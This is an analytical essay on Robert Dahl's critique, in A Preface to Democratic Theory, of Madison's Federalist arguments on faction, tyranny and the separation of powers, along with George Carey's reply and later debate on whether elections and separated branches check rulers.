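# Dahl's critique of Madisonian democratic theory

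## What Madison argued and what Dahl set out to test

In the opening chapter of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl criticized James Madison's account of what keeps a popular government from turning into a tyranny. Madison had argued for the new American Constitution in 1787 and 1788. He held that a republic is safer when it is large and contains many competing interests, and that officials must have both the power and the motive to block one another. Dahl restated this argument as a series of definitions and hypotheses so that readers could check each step. He thought that several steps failed, and that a society's groups and norms restrain its rulers more than its constitution does.

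Madison made his case mostly in *The Federalist*, a series of essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under the pen name Publius. The essays appeared in New York City between 27 October 1787 and 28 May 1788. *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023), by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, describes them as primarily political documents meant to persuade the people of New York to ratify the Constitution. Most scholars attribute numbers 49 to 58 to Madison, though some doubt remains.

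### The large republic

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defines a faction as a number of citizens, "whether amounting to a majority or minority of the whole", who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the lasting interests of the community. He considers two remedies, removing the causes of faction and controlling its effects, and quickly rejects the first. Abolishing liberty would remove the causes but would be worse than faction itself. Giving everyone the same opinions and interests is impossible, because people reason imperfectly, grow attached to their own conclusions and differ in their ability to acquire property. Unequal property is in his view the most common and durable source of faction. It sets creditors against debtors and landowners against manufacturers, so a legislature that votes on debts or taxes resembles a court in which the parties to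 the case are also the judges. Madison does not expect wise leaders to resolve these conflicts, because "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

Madison therefore turns to controlling the effects of faction, which depend on the faction's size. A minority faction can obstruct the government and disturb the peace, but the majority can vote it down. A majority faction cannot be outvoted, so the problem is to stop an oppressive majority while preserving popular government. Madison sees only two ways to do this. Either something must prevent the same passion or interest from taking hold of a majority at one time, or the majority must be unable to organise. He refuses to rely on conscience or religion because, he argues, they do not reliably restrain individuals and they lose force as the number of people acting together grows.

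Madison's remedy is a republic, by which he means government through elected representatives, and it must be large. Representatives may judge the public good better than the people would if they met in person. Madison admits that schemers can also win office and betray their voters, but he thinks a large republic lowers that risk because it offers more good candidates for each seat and a large electorate is harder to corrupt.

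Madison puts more weight on the number of interests. He writes that if you "extend the sphere", a majority is less likely to have a common motive for invading the rights of others. Even if such a motive exists, the people who feel it will have more trouble discovering their strength and acting together. People with dishonourable aims also distrust one another more as the number whose agreement they need grows. So a rage for paper money or for cancelling debts might sweep one state but not the whole Union. Later writers call this the argument for the extended republic.

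### Officials who can resist one another

Madison turns from the danger posed by citizens to the danger posed by officials in a series of essays that begins by answering critics who complained that the Constitution mixed legislative, executive and judicial power. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), he agrees that the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands is tyranny, a definition Dahl later declined to use, but denies that the remedy is to separate the branches completely. The critics relied on Montesquieu, the French political philosopher, whose own model was Britain, where the king appointed the judges and could veto laws. Madison reads Montesquieu as objecting only when the same people hold the whole power of more than one department. He then reviews the American state constitutions and finds none that keeps the departments absolutely separate.

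In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison goes further and argues that some mixing of powers is indispensable. Unless each department has some constitutional control over the others, he writes, the separation "can never in practice, be duly maintained". He calls written limits alone "parchment barriers" and takes his evidence from two states. Virginia's constitution declared the three departments separate but left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their livelihood. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, complained that the legislature had decided cases that belonged to the courts and had habitually directed the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official council of censors, sitting in 1783 and 1784, found that the legislature had violated jury trial, varied judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed, and passed public bills without first printing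 them for public consideration. The council also found frequent breaches by the executive, which Madison attributes largely to the war and to the legislature's own wishes. Two states are a small sample, and Jefferson was not a neutral witness, but the cases support Madison's narrower point that a legislature can ignore a boundary that nobody has the means to defend.

Jefferson had proposed that any two of the three branches, each by a two-thirds vote, should be able to appeal to the people by calling a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. In *The Federalist 49* (1788), Madison accepts such appeals for great occasions but not as the ordinary safeguard. He argues that two branches might combine against the third, and that frequent appeals would wear away the respect that even a good government needs and stir up public passions. His "greatest objection" is that the legislators,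 who have the most friends and relations around the country, would probably win seats in the convention and judge their own conduct. In *The Federalist 50* (1788), he considers appeals at regular intervals, and by the next essay he has set aside all such outside remedies as inadequate.

*The Federalist 51* (1788) covers what remains, the internal design of the government. Each department should have "a will of its own", so the members of one should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another or setting their pay. Madison allows an exception for appointing judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon ends any dependence on whoever chose them. The main safeguard is to give those who run each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". A veto is one such means. The motive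 comes from tying the officeholder's own interest to the rights of the office, which is the point of Madison's best-known sentence, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He needs both the means and the motive, because a president who holds a veto but gains nothing by using it will not slow a legislature down much.

Madison intends these arrangements to supplement elections. He calls dependence on the people "the primary controul" and the checks inside government "auxiliary precautions". Since the legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, he would divide it into two chambers, chosen in different ways. Since the executive is weak, he would strengthen it, but he doubts that an absolute veto is the answer, because an executive might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions or might treacherously abuse it in a crisis. Federalism adds another check, because the state and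 national governments control each other and each also divides power internally.

Halfway through the same essay, Madison returns to the theme of number 10 and writes that a republic must guard society against its rulers and also guard one part of society against another. Separated powers mainly address the first need, and a multiplicity of interests addresses the second, so a good argument for one does not automatically support the other. A country might have independent branches that all serve the same majority.

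### Dahl's way of reading him

Dahl took his doctorate at Yale in 1940, spent five years in government agencies and the army, and returned in 1946 to teach at Yale for almost all of his career. With several colleagues he built a department that applied the methods of social science to large political questions. The *Preface* grew out of a graduate seminar and the Walgreen lectures he gave at the University of Chicago. The political theorist Richard Krouse writes in *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982) that Dahl wanted to expose the weaknesses of two traditions, the Madisonian and the majority-rule "populist" one, and replace them with a more coherent and realistic theory. The replacement is the theory of polyarchy, Dahl's word for real political systems that come reasonably close to democracy.

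Krouse distinguishes two methods in the book. In what Dahl calls the method of maximization, the theorist names a goal and asks which conditions are necessary and sufficient for reaching it as fully as possible. In the descriptive method, the theorist identifies what the systems people ordinarily call democratic have in common, then looks for the conditions that produce it. The Madison chapter is structured like the first method, with a goal and the conditions for reaching it.

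Dahl begins his case for recasting an eighteenth-century political argument in this form by remarking that compromise may be a virtue in social life without being one in social theory. He reads the Madisonian theory as a compromise between the power of majorities and the power of minorities, and also between the political equality of all adult citizens and the wish to limit what those citizens can do. It has lasted as a political system, and Americans seem to like it, but Dahl argues that as a theory it "delicately papers over a number of cracks".

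Sorting the statements by kind makes the argument's flaws easier to find. A definition can be clumsy or unhelpful, but no observation will refute it. A statement of what people ought to aim at needs moral argument, and a claim about how people behave needs evidence. Dahl's first hypothesis is a claim about behaviour. It holds that any individual or group will tyrannize over others if no external checks restrain it, meaning that nobody else can reward or penalise its conduct. He insists that only experience can test this. In ordinary prose, a writer can move from "tyranny means power in one set of hands" to "power in one set of hands leads to oppression" without the reader noticing that the first is a definition and the second a prediction.

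Before he attributes any of this to Madison, Dahl qualifies the attribution in three ways.

1. Many political leaders of the time shared the ideas. Dahl turns to Madison because Madison explained them best, and he doubts that any other American political writing contains a piece of theory as compactly logical as number 10.
2. Madison left some of his assumptions about facts, definitions and values unstated, so Dahl supplies them. He calls this "a risky business" and says that he has tried in every instance to make the position more coherent and never to weaken it.
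3. It is "a little unfair" to treat Madison as a political theorist. He was a working politician in the middle of a fight, persuading, softening and exaggerating as the occasion required. Dahl goes ahead because Madison has so deeply shaped how Americans think about democracy.

The second qualification matters most for judging the critique. If a premise that Dahl supplied is false, the fault may lie in his reconstruction rather than in *The Federalist*. Dahl admits that he is after "a style of argument" and not a perfect copy of Madison's words. This report calls his reconstruction "the Madisonian argument" to distinguish it from what Madison wrote.

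### The goal and its two conditions

The goal of the Madisonian argument is a non-tyrannical republic. Dahl calls the statement that Americans ought to pursue it the Madisonian axiom. A republic, in the definition he takes over from Madison, draws all its powers directly or indirectly from the great body of the people, and its officials serve at pleasure, for a limited period or during good behaviour. Tyranny, for Dahl's purposes, is any severe deprivation of a natural right. He finds that nobody at the Constitutional Convention seriously questioned the goal, so nobody had to defend it, and he reconstructs the reasoning that probably lay behind it:

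1. Natural rights ought to be attained.
2. Attaining natural rights is the same thing as non-tyranny.
3. A republic is necessary for non-tyranny, although it is not sufficient.

The third step explains why the goal has two parts. If only a republic can avoid tyranny, but some republics are still tyrannical, the goal must be a government that is both republican and non-tyrannical. Hamilton rejected this step because he thought a constitutional monarchy might also avoid tyranny. His contemporaries treated the challenge as irrelevant, which Dahl considers lucky for the country's stability but unlucky for political theory.

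Hypothesis 5 then names what such a republic requires. At least two conditions are necessary, according to Dahl's reconstruction:

- The first condition is that the country avoids the accumulation of all legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands.
- The second is that it controls factions well enough that they do not succeed in acting against the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community.

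These are recognisably the concerns of Federalist 47 and 10. The argument depends on the word "necessary". Current is a necessary condition for an electric lamp to light, because the lamp stays dark without it. It is not a sufficient condition, because the bulb may have burnt out. Pulling the plug is sufficient to put the lamp out, but it is not necessary, because turning off the switch would also work.

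Hypothesis 5 gives two necessary conditions for a non-tyrannical republic: its powers are not all in the same hands, and its factions are under control. A republic that gathered all its powers in one body and still respected everyone's rights would refute the hypothesis. One that divided its powers and became tyrannical anyway would not, because the hypothesis does not imply that meeting both conditions prevents tyranny. Nor does it establish that a country must use the American method of vetoes and separate elections to keep its powers out of the same hands.

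Many of Madison's own claims are of neither kind. In number 10 he writes that a large republic makes an oppressive majority "less probable", and a single oppressive majority in a large country would not refute that. In number 48, however, he does treat mutual control between the branches as necessary. Casting the conditions as necessary made the argument sharper but also easier to refute, so an objection to Dahl's version may not apply to Madison's claims about what is likely.

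Dahl makes three criticisms of the Madisonian argument. First, its premises do not establish that constitutional checks are needed to prevent tyranny. Second, it gives an advantage to minorities that already hold wealth, status or power, because they can use the checks to block a majority that threatens their position. Third, it neglects the restraints on rulers that arise from society itself. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a handbook chapter about the book, describes Dahl as sharing Madison's aim of preventing the arbitrary use of power but holding that success depends on social rather than constitutional factors. Dahl returned to the 1956 book in *Reflections on A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1991) and in a long afterword to the expanded edition of 2006, where he re-evaluated the Madisonian theory in light of later research.

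## Tyranny: two definitions and the trouble with each

In the Madisonian argument, the first condition for achieving a non-tyrannical republic is that no person or group holds all legislative, executive and judicial power. Dahl considers two definitions of tyranny and objects to both. If tyranny means the accumulation of all these powers, the condition is true by definition and uninformative about politics. If tyranny means the severe deprivation of a natural right, the condition is a claim about politics, but nobody can test it without first settling which rights count and how much of a loss is severe.

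### Tyranny as accumulated power

Madison's definition in Federalist 47 covers accumulation in the hands "of one, a few, or many", so an elected assembly can be as tyrannical as a king. With this definition in place, the first condition follows in three steps:

1. Tyranny means the accumulation of all powers in the same hands.
2. Tyranny is undesirable.
3. Therefore a country should avoid the accumulation of all powers in the same hands.

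Dahl calls this version of the argument "essentially trivial". It defines tyranny as accumulated power, so no event could count against its conclusion. Someone who defines a dangerous dog as a dog off its lead can prove in the same way that leads are necessary for avoiding dangerous dogs, without learning which dogs bite.

The definition also makes it harder to say why tyranny is undesirable. People agree that tyranny is bad because they associate it with persecution, confiscation and imprisonment without trial. If the word refers only to an arrangement of offices, a defender of the argument has to explain why that arrangement is bad. The obvious explanation is that it leads to those abuses, but that is a prediction and needs evidence.

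Madison seems to have believed the prediction. In Federalist 47 he calls his point about accumulated power a "political truth", which would be an odd way to describe a choice of definition. In Federalist 48 he warns that legislative usurpations, by assembling all power in the same hands, "must lead to the same tyranny" as executive ones. Accumulated power cannot lead to tyranny if it already is tyranny, so Madison is treating tyranny here as an effect of accumulated power.

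### Tyranny as a loss of rights

Dahl therefore sets Madison's definition aside and adopts his own Definition 2, under which tyranny is "every severe deprivation of a natural right". He thinks that Madison reached the Federalist 47 definition by starting from something like Definition 2 and adding a factual premise. Dahl numbers that premise Hypothesis 2 and reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

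1. The accumulation of all powers in the same hands eliminates external checks (Hypothesis 2).
2. The elimination of external checks produces tyranny (from Hypothesis 1, which holds that anyone without external checks will tyrannize over others).
3. Therefore the accumulation of all powers in the same hands produces tyranny.

Both premises are now claims about how people and institutions behave, and either could be false. Hypothesis 2 would be false, for example, if a ruling assembly held all three powers but still feared the next election. The argument is therefore easier to refute than before, but it is now informative. Definition 2 also applies regardless of the size of the ruling group, so a majority that severely deprives people of their rights is as tyrannical as a monarch who does the same.

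The terms "natural right" and "severe" make this definition ambiguous. Madison's contemporaries did not fully agree on which rights were natural, and Dahl observes that their agreement was mostly abstract, which left plenty of room for dispute in particular cases. He also knew of no Madisonian who had satisfactorily explained how far a government could limit a right before it became tyrannical. Dahl does find a minimum standard, since Madison no doubt agreed with his contemporaries that curtailing a natural right without a person's "consent" was severe enough to be tyrannical. But Dahl considers the ambiguity so deep that he doubts any rewording can fix it.

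Someone must also decide whether a law is tyrannical. A majority will rarely condemn its own laws. If anyone who feels wronged may decide, every unpopular law counts as tyranny. A court could decide instead, but its judges would then have great power over everyone's rights, and Madison's theory was supposed to explain how to restrain people with such power.

Dahl concludes that tyranny in this sense has "no operational meaning", a phrase Carey (1995) quotes in *In Defense of the Constitution*. A term has operational meaning when its user can say what observations would show whether it applies. Dahl held Madison's majority-rule rivals to the same standard. Krouse describes how Dahl took the populist ideals of popular sovereignty, political equality and majority rule and specified eight observable conditions for achieving them as fully as possible.

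### The same problem with faction

The second condition, the control of factions, is just as hard to test. Madison defines a faction partly by its hostility to other people's rights and the community's lasting interests. To tell whether a group is a faction, an observer therefore has to know what those rights and interests are, as well as the group's size and demands.

Law & Liberty's *The Basic Decency of Republican Self-Government*, a tribute to the political theorist George Carey by a former student, reports that Dahl thought Madison's definition of faction incoherent because no group admits to opposing the public good. Creditors who oppose paper money, for example, say they are protecting the nation's credit, while debtors who want it say they are rescuing trade. "Incoherent" seems too strong, since a group can be wrong about the public good without admitting it, just as a company can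 be insolvent while its directors deny it. But a company's accounts can show that it is insolvent, and Madison does not say what evidence would show that a group is a faction.

Definition 2 also brings back some of the triviality that Dahl wanted to avoid. If tyranny is the severe deprivation of a natural right, then a republic in which a faction severely violates someone's natural rights is tyrannical by definition, and nobody needs history or psychology to show that avoiding tyranny requires preventing such violations. The second condition also requires protecting lasting interests, but a republic could fail to do this without being tyrannical. A reckless issue of paper money, for example, might damage a country's trade for a generation without taking away anybody's natural rights.

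### Slavery, a steep tax and a benevolent ruler

Three cases show where the definitions differ and how much the vagueness matters.

Under the Federalist 47 definition, a state that permits slavery is not a tyranny if its legislature, executive and judiciary are separate, whatever it allows slaveholders to do. The definition is about branches of government. Extending it to private households would cover slaveholders, who make rules for the people they enslave, judge them and punish them, but it would also cover the parents of small children.

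Definition 2 handles slavery better. Enslaved people lose their liberty without consent, which is a severe deprivation even by the minimum standard that Dahl attributes to Madison's generation. But the answer still depends on whose rights count. In a 2005 article, Dahl objected that Madison's conception of basic rights excluded women, African Americans and American Indians, who together made up more than half of the adult population. Someone with that conception could accept Definition 2 and still not count American slavery as tyranny. Anyone who rejects the exclusion can see that slavery violates a natural right without having a complete list of such rights, so a vague definition can still have clear cases.

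A steep tax is much harder to classify. Suppose an elected majority passes a 70 per cent tax on large estates, and independent courts enforce it. The powers remain in different hands, so the tax is not tyranny under the Federalist 47 definition. Under Definition 2, the answer depends on whether property is a natural right and whether losing 70 per cent of an estate is severe. The consent standard does not settle the question. If each taxpayer must consent personally, one objector makes any tax tyrannical. If the consent of elected representatives is enough, no tax they pass can be tyrannical, even one that takes everything. Dahl's complaint about vagueness is strongest in cases like this, and most political disputes look more like this case than like slavery.

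Suppose that one ruler makes the laws, enforces them and tries every case, but treats all his subjects justly for thirty years. Under the Federalist 47 definition he is a tyrant from his first day. Under Definition 2 he is not, unless the missing list of natural rights includes a right to self-government. If he also faced no outside rewards or penalties, his reign would refute Hypothesis 1, which allows no exceptions. Definition 2 at least makes it possible to investigate whether anyone has held all three powers without being a tyrant, which the Federalist 47 definition rules out in advance.

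### Carey's reply

In a 1978 reply to Dahl and other critics in the *American Political Science Review*, George Carey argued that Dahl created most of the difficulty himself by replacing Madison's definition of tyranny. According to Carey, Madison was worried about two dangers. One was that officials would use their powers arbitrarily against the people they governed, which Carey calls governmental tyranny. The other was that a majority of citizens would oppress a minority, which Madison discussed as a problem of faction. Carey admits that *The Federalist* uses only the word "tyranny" and that he added "governmental" to keep the two dangers apart.

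Carey finds the idea of governmental tyranny, in which the danger comes from people in office, in a long line of writers. Aristotle connected tyranny with one person's arbitrary rule. John Locke wrote that power becomes tyranny when its holders, whether one or many, use it to "impoverish, harass, or subdue" the people it was meant to protect. The Essex Result, a Massachusetts political tract of the revolutionary period, asked what chance of acquittal an innocent person would have if the same party were "legislator, accuser, judge and executioner". In Federalist 47, Madison quotes Montesquieu's warning that a judge who also made the laws would have arbitrary control over people's lives.

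Federalist 10, on the other hand, deals with citizens who oppress other citizens, and Carey points out that Madison does not rely there on vetoes or separate branches to control majorities. Carey also cites Federalist 51, where Madison turns from the separation of powers back to the argument of Federalist 10 and marks it as a new point with the word "Second".

Carey says Dahl missed this division because the definition "severe deprivation of a natural right" suits the problem of majority faction, and Dahl then applied it to essays about officials. As a result, Dahl treated Madison's remedies for governmental tyranny as remedies for oppressive majorities. Carey makes the same criticism of political scientist James MacGregor Burns, who asked in *The Deadlock of Democracy* (1963) why Madison needed checks and balances if the variety of interests in a large republic was already enough to protect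 minorities. Carey answers that the checks were there to restrain officials, which a large population does not do by itself.

Carey also answers the case of the benevolent ruler. He concedes that someone could hold all the powers of government without placing himself above the law or ruling for private gain, and he assumes that Madison could imagine this too. But Madison was designing a constitution to last, and Carey imagines him replying that over a long period a concentration of power "will inevitably result in governmental tyranny", since benevolent dictators and philosopher kings are hard to come by. Dahl would not have disputed that such rulers are rare. He says the same about philosopher kings, in almost the same words, in a sentence from the *Preface* reproduced on the web page *Philosopher Kings* (2003).

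### How much of the dilemma survives

Carey is right that Madison had two dangers in mind, and Madison states both explicitly in Federalist 51. Dahl later conceded a related mistake in *Reflections on A Preface to Democratic Theory*. He had misread Federalist 49, the essay on special conventions, when he attributed to Madison three reasons why elections would not be enough to prevent tyranny. A critic who merges the two dangers will tend to see every check on officials as a check on voters.

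Even so, the two dangers can occur together. An elected legislature that takes over the work of the courts to punish an unpopular minority is both abusing its office and carrying out the wishes of a majority. Hamilton connected the two when he warned, in a line that Dahl quotes, "Give all power to the many, they will oppress the few." Although the line is Hamilton's and not Madison's, it shows that Dahl did not invent the connection.

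Carey also suggests in a footnote that an oppressive majority commits tyrannous acts, while concentrated power creates a lasting condition of tyranny. The slavery case counts against this distinction, because citizens held other people in slavery for generations under governments with separate branches. Some readers may also give the distinction little weight because it appears only in a footnote.

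Governmental tyranny escapes the dilemma only in part. Like Dahl, Carey treats tyranny as a consequence of concentrated power when he writes that such power will result in tyranny over time. He has therefore also given up the Federalist 47 definition, and his claim needs evidence just as Dahl's reconstruction does. He changes only the consequence, from the loss of natural rights to arbitrary rule.

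Arbitrary rule is easier to recognise. An observer can find out whether officials punish people under laws passed after the act, exempt themselves from the rules or decide similar cases differently for no stated reason. But counting one body's power to both make laws and judge cases as evidence of arbitrariness would make the claim true by definition again.

Carey's definition is clearer because it covers fewer cases. Officials can consistently enforce a cruel law, such as a slave code, so on Carey's account slavery would mostly count as faction, the oppression of one part of society by another, rather than tyranny. The steep tax would also count as faction if officials collected it by the rules. To judge either case, a reader has to go back to the rights of citizens and the lasting interests of the community, which Carey's distinction does not make more precise.

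Montesquieu's reasoning suggests another way to defend Madison. In the passage Madison quotes, Montesquieu says that people have no liberty under a government that unites legislative and executive power, because "apprehensions may arise" about what it will do. The subjects of the benevolent ruler would have reason to worry even if he never harmed them, since nothing would protect them if he changed his mind. On this view, accumulated power is bad in itself because it leaves people insecure. This is a moral claim and not just a definition, so a defender would have to argue for it.

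### The charge of positivism

Carey says that Madison's definition in Federalist 47 is not ambiguous or meaningless, "except, perhaps, to the extreme positivist". To a strict positivist, a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or observation could help confirm or refute it. The remark does not answer Dahl, who called the Federalist 47 definition trivial and directed his complaint about operational meaning at natural rights. It is fairly easy to observe whether one body holds all the powers of government.

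Douglas Morgan of Northwestern University made a better version of the charge in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"* (1957). He called Dahl's case against Madison "procedural and perhaps more peripheral than profound" and complained that Dahl had left the central ethical questions unexplored. He compared moral judgment to a headache. Contrary evidence will not persuade a person with a headache that their head does not hurt, and a Madisonian who sees wanton torture might likewise say that "no calculation of votes" could show that tolerating it was right. If so, people can know that something is tyrannical without a public test for tyranny.

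Dahl did not claim that every useful concept needs such a test. In *A Rejoinder* (1957), he referred readers to the philosopher Carl Hempel on the limits of operationalism, the view that a concept gets its meaning from the procedure for measuring it. He also referred them to the political scientist David Easton on the dangers of applying operationalism to politics too early. Dahl may not always have kept to those limits, but these references make "extreme positivist" a poor description of him.

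Morgan's argument works well for torture and slavery, where the wrong is plain. It does not help with the estate tax, because the tax's supporters and opponents may each be certain they are right. Carey replies to critics of Madison's definition of faction that Madison believed in objective standards of justice, and that people who reject such standards cannot enter Madison's system. But two people can believe in objective rights and still disagree about whether a 70 per cent tax violates one. To settle the matter with Definition 2, they would first need to agree on what the right to property includes, which Madison's theory does not define.

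## External checks: does the argument show that separated powers are needed?

Suppose everyone agreed that imprisoning critics without trial is tyranny. The Madisonian argument would still have to show that a country cannot prevent it without separating its powers. That part of the argument has four steps:

1. Any person or group will tyrannize over others if no external check restrains them.
2. A republic that wants to avoid tyranny therefore needs some external check on whoever governs it.
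3. Elections are an external check, but they are not enough.
4. The republic must therefore keep legislative, executive and judicial power out of the same hands.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 4 does not follow from the other steps, because something besides separate branches might make up for what elections lack. Steps 1 and 3 are claims about how people behave, and there is little evidence for either.

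### Does everyone without external checks become a tyrant?

Step 1 is Hypothesis 1. Dahl derives two narrower claims from it, that an unchecked minority will tyrannize a majority and an unchecked majority will tyrannize a minority. He finds that the *Federalist* is much more concerned with the majority. It treats the legislature as the majority's stronghold and shows no deep distrust of the executive, because it expects the executive to side with the minority of wealth and status. Dahl thinks this expectation was wrong. Hypothesis 1 doesn't justify treating the two dangers differently, since it applies to everyone equally.

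Dahl identifies two ways Madison supported the hypothesis. One was to list historical examples, such as those from Greece and Rome. Examples of unchecked rulers who became tyrants prove that this can happen, but not that it always does. To find out how often it happens, a historian would have to start with a list of unchecked rulers and count the tyrants among them, because a list of tyrants leaves out the unchecked rulers who never became tyrants.

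The other method was to derive the hypothesis from assumptions about human nature, which Dahl compares to those of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The assumptions are that people, given the chance, pursue their desires until they are satisfied, and that they desire power over others because it is pleasant in itself and helps them get other things they want. Dahl illustrates this outlook with remarks from the debates of 1787 and 1788, including Hamilton's "Men love power" and George Mason's prediction that people who hold power will always increase it when they can.

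Even if Mason was right, increasing one's power is different from severely depriving other people of their rights. A governor might want more power to build roads. Someone who loves power may also want to be admired or to avoid trouble, and the assumption that people love power does not show that this desire will outweigh all the others.

People who shared this view of human nature also disagreed about what to do about it. William Lenoir used it against the Constitution that Madison was defending, complaining in the North Carolina debates that the document placed "unlimited confidence" in rulers despite their thirst for power. Benjamin Franklin warned the Convention about ambition and avarice because he wanted the executive to serve without a salary, so that the love of money would not reinforce the love of power.

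Hypothesis 1 also doesn't distinguish between strong and weak checks. Dahl's definition of an external check includes any penalty that a person expects from someone else, so a king who fears assassination or his brother's contempt is externally checked. Read literally, the definition even covers a king who expects God to punish him. Hardly any ruler is entirely unchecked in this sense, so the hypothesis is difficult to refute. But it is not very useful for designing a constitution, because a designer needs to know how large and how likely a penalty must be to change what officials do.

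A weaker claim, that people with a lot of power and little to fear often abuse it, is much easier to believe. Madison may not have needed more than that. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already advised constitution-makers to treat every man as a knave, while admitting that not every man is one. But the weaker claim supports only the conclusion that a republic without external checks would seriously risk tyranny, though it might still escape it.

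### Conscience, habit and training

If Hypothesis 1 is true, internal restraint is never enough by itself. A prize essay from the Independent Institute describes a familiar reading of the American founders, in which their system does not rely on virtue. Its evidence includes Madison's statement in Federalist 51 that if angels governed, "neither external nor internal controls on government" would be necessary. Madison seems to use "internal controls" to mean arrangements inside the government, such as vetoes, rather than conscience.

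People who fall well short of angels can still refuse to torture prisoners. In Federalist 10, Madison declines to rely on conscience or religion, but that does not mean he thought they never worked. In Federalist 55, he says that republican government depends on people's better qualities more than any other form does. In Federalist 57, he expects duty and gratitude, as well as interest and ambition, to keep representatives loyal to the people. Hypothesis 1 is therefore stronger than anything Madison consistently believed. This is a fair objection to Dahl's reconstruction, but it does not show that separated powers are needed. If conscience and habit restrain some officials some of the time, the need for any particular external check depends on how often conscience and habit fail.

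Internal restraint also affects whether external checks work, because somebody has to apply the penalties. A judge who rules against the president who appointed her usually gains nothing by it, but she may do it because she was trained to follow the law and would think less of herself otherwise. If only outside penalties could make officials behave well, she would need another official to penalise her for ruling dishonestly, and that official would need one too. Madison tries to avoid this endless series by having ambitious officials restrain each other.

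### Are elections enough?

An elected assembly that held all three powers would still have to fear the next election, so the Madisonian argument also needs the premise that elections alone are not a sufficient check.

Madison's strongest evidence for the premise comes from Virginia. In a passage that Madison used and Dahl repeats, Jefferson wrote that 173 despots, the members of the state's legislature, "would surely be as oppressive as one" and that "elective despotism" was not what Americans had fought for. Virginians elected this legislature, yet it took over work that belonged to the courts and the executive. This example shows that elections did not keep the branches within their boundaries, but not that elections failed to prevent tyranny, if tyranny means a severe loss of natural rights, because a legislature can take over a court's case and still decide it fairly.

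Without the three reasons Dahl mistakenly drew from Federalist 49, the premise has less support in Madison's own words than the *Preface* suggested. But there are other reasons to doubt that elections are enough. An official can do a great deal of harm between elections, and one who is not running again has no election to fear. Voters cannot punish an abuse they never hear about. Each voter also has only one vote to judge hundreds of decisions, so someone who objects to imprisoning critics may still vote for the government because of its tax policy. And if most voters want the critics in prison, they will reward the abuse.

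Officials can also interfere with the elections that are supposed to restrain them. *What's Wrong with Democratic Theory?* develops this concern, arguing that the separation of powers was originally a defence against "cabal, intrigue, and corruption" even more than against tyranny. On this account, Montesquieu's warning about united powers applies to a government whose officials are all elected by voters, if a small group controls the whole government. This is a better argument for step 3 than the one from Virginia, since an official who can disable a check has little reason to fear it. However, the phrase about cabal is weak evidence of what the framers expected from separate branches, because Hamilton wrote it in Federalist 68 while defending the use of electors to choose the president.

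Some recent scholars trust elections much more. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that politics and public opinion restrain modern presidents more effectively than the separation of powers does. Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, quotes their description of the doctrine as "suffering through an enfeebled old age". Their view would be hard to accept for abuses that the public cannot see or approves of. Still, examples of elections that failed to prevent abuse are not enough to establish the Madisonian argument, which treats the division of powers as necessary and so requires elections to be inadequate in every republic without it.

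### Why this remedy?

If elections do fall short everywhere, a republic would need something in addition to them, but separate branches are only one candidate. Franklin's proposal to pay no salary was another. A free press might expose abuses, and state governments might resist them.

The variety of interests in a large republic might also serve as an external check. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, quoted in a note in Carey's *Separation of Powers and the Madisonian Model* (1978), went further than Burns and thought that Madison's argument in Federalist 10 destroyed Madison's own case for separated powers. Carey's reply to Burns applies here too, since a variety of interests among citizens does not stop a police chief from taking bribes.

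The first condition in the Madisonian argument is also easier to meet than it looks, because it only forbids putting *all* three powers in the same hands. A country whose legislature chooses and dismisses the executive meets it as long as the courts are independent. Ackerman (2000), in *The New Separation of Powers*, argues for such a system, in which the cabinet depends on parliament but is constrained by a constitutional court and other independent bodies. So even a sound argument for the first condition would not justify a separately elected president with a veto, and many parliamentary states have done without one.

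Dahl later pointed out that the Constitutional Convention had twice approved an executive chosen by the legislature. The Virginia Plan, which Madison helped to draft, had proposed the same thing at the start of the Convention's debates. The delegates voted for legislative selection in July 1787 and did not settle on presidential electors until September. People committed to separating powers thus came close to creating a government without an independently chosen president.

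The votes do not show that the delegates were indifferent to the executive's independence. The version they approved in late July limited the executive to a single seven-year term, so that nobody would have to please the legislature to win a second. Madison argued that month that an executive chosen by the legislature would depend on it too much. The delegates disagreed about how to make the executive independent enough, and they settled on the presidency late in the summer after trying other plans.

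*Madisonian Separation of Powers* interprets Madison's theory as an attempt to establish processes through which a country could rearrange the powers of its departments as it gained experience. Perhaps, then, he never meant to single out one arrangement. This reading fits the Convention's changes of mind and makes Madison less vulnerable to the charge that he overlooked alternatives. But anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that a country needs a specific division of powers to avoid tyranny.

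Waldron's defense of the separation of powers does not depend on Hypothesis 1. He values what he calls articulated governance, in which a government acts through distinct stages instead of simply deciding to do something about a person. A legislature makes a general rule, a court decides whether somebody has broken it, and the executive carries out the judgment. People have reason to want this even from rulers who would never tyrannize over anyone, because they can know in advance what they may do and can defend themselves in court. Waldron's argument supports separate stages, but it does not obviously support a veto, which brings the executive into lawmaking.

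### Why would one official restrain another?

The American remedy works only if officials can penalize each other and have a reason to do so. Congress can cut an agency's budget, reject the president's nominees, or impeach and remove the president. A veto is less clearly a penalty. It stops a bill without necessarily punishing anyone who voted for it, and legislators may even benefit if their voters wanted the bill and blame the president for its defeat.

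The veto therefore fits badly into a theory that defines checks as rewards and penalties, which is a weakness in Dahl's reconstruction. People sometimes refrain from tyranny because they lack the means, and a veto can deprive a legislature of the means. But a lack of legal means restrains officials only if other people take the law seriously. A president's veto achieves nothing if soldiers and clerks will carry out the bill anyway.

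Courts have the same problem, since they depend on the executive to enforce their orders. In July 1974, the Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his White House conversations. Nixon complied, and he resigned about two weeks later, after leaders of his own party told him he had lost the support he needed to survive an impeachment trial. The order mattered because he would probably have lost his remaining support in Congress and among the public if he had defied it. A president whose supporters approved of defiance would have had less reason to obey.

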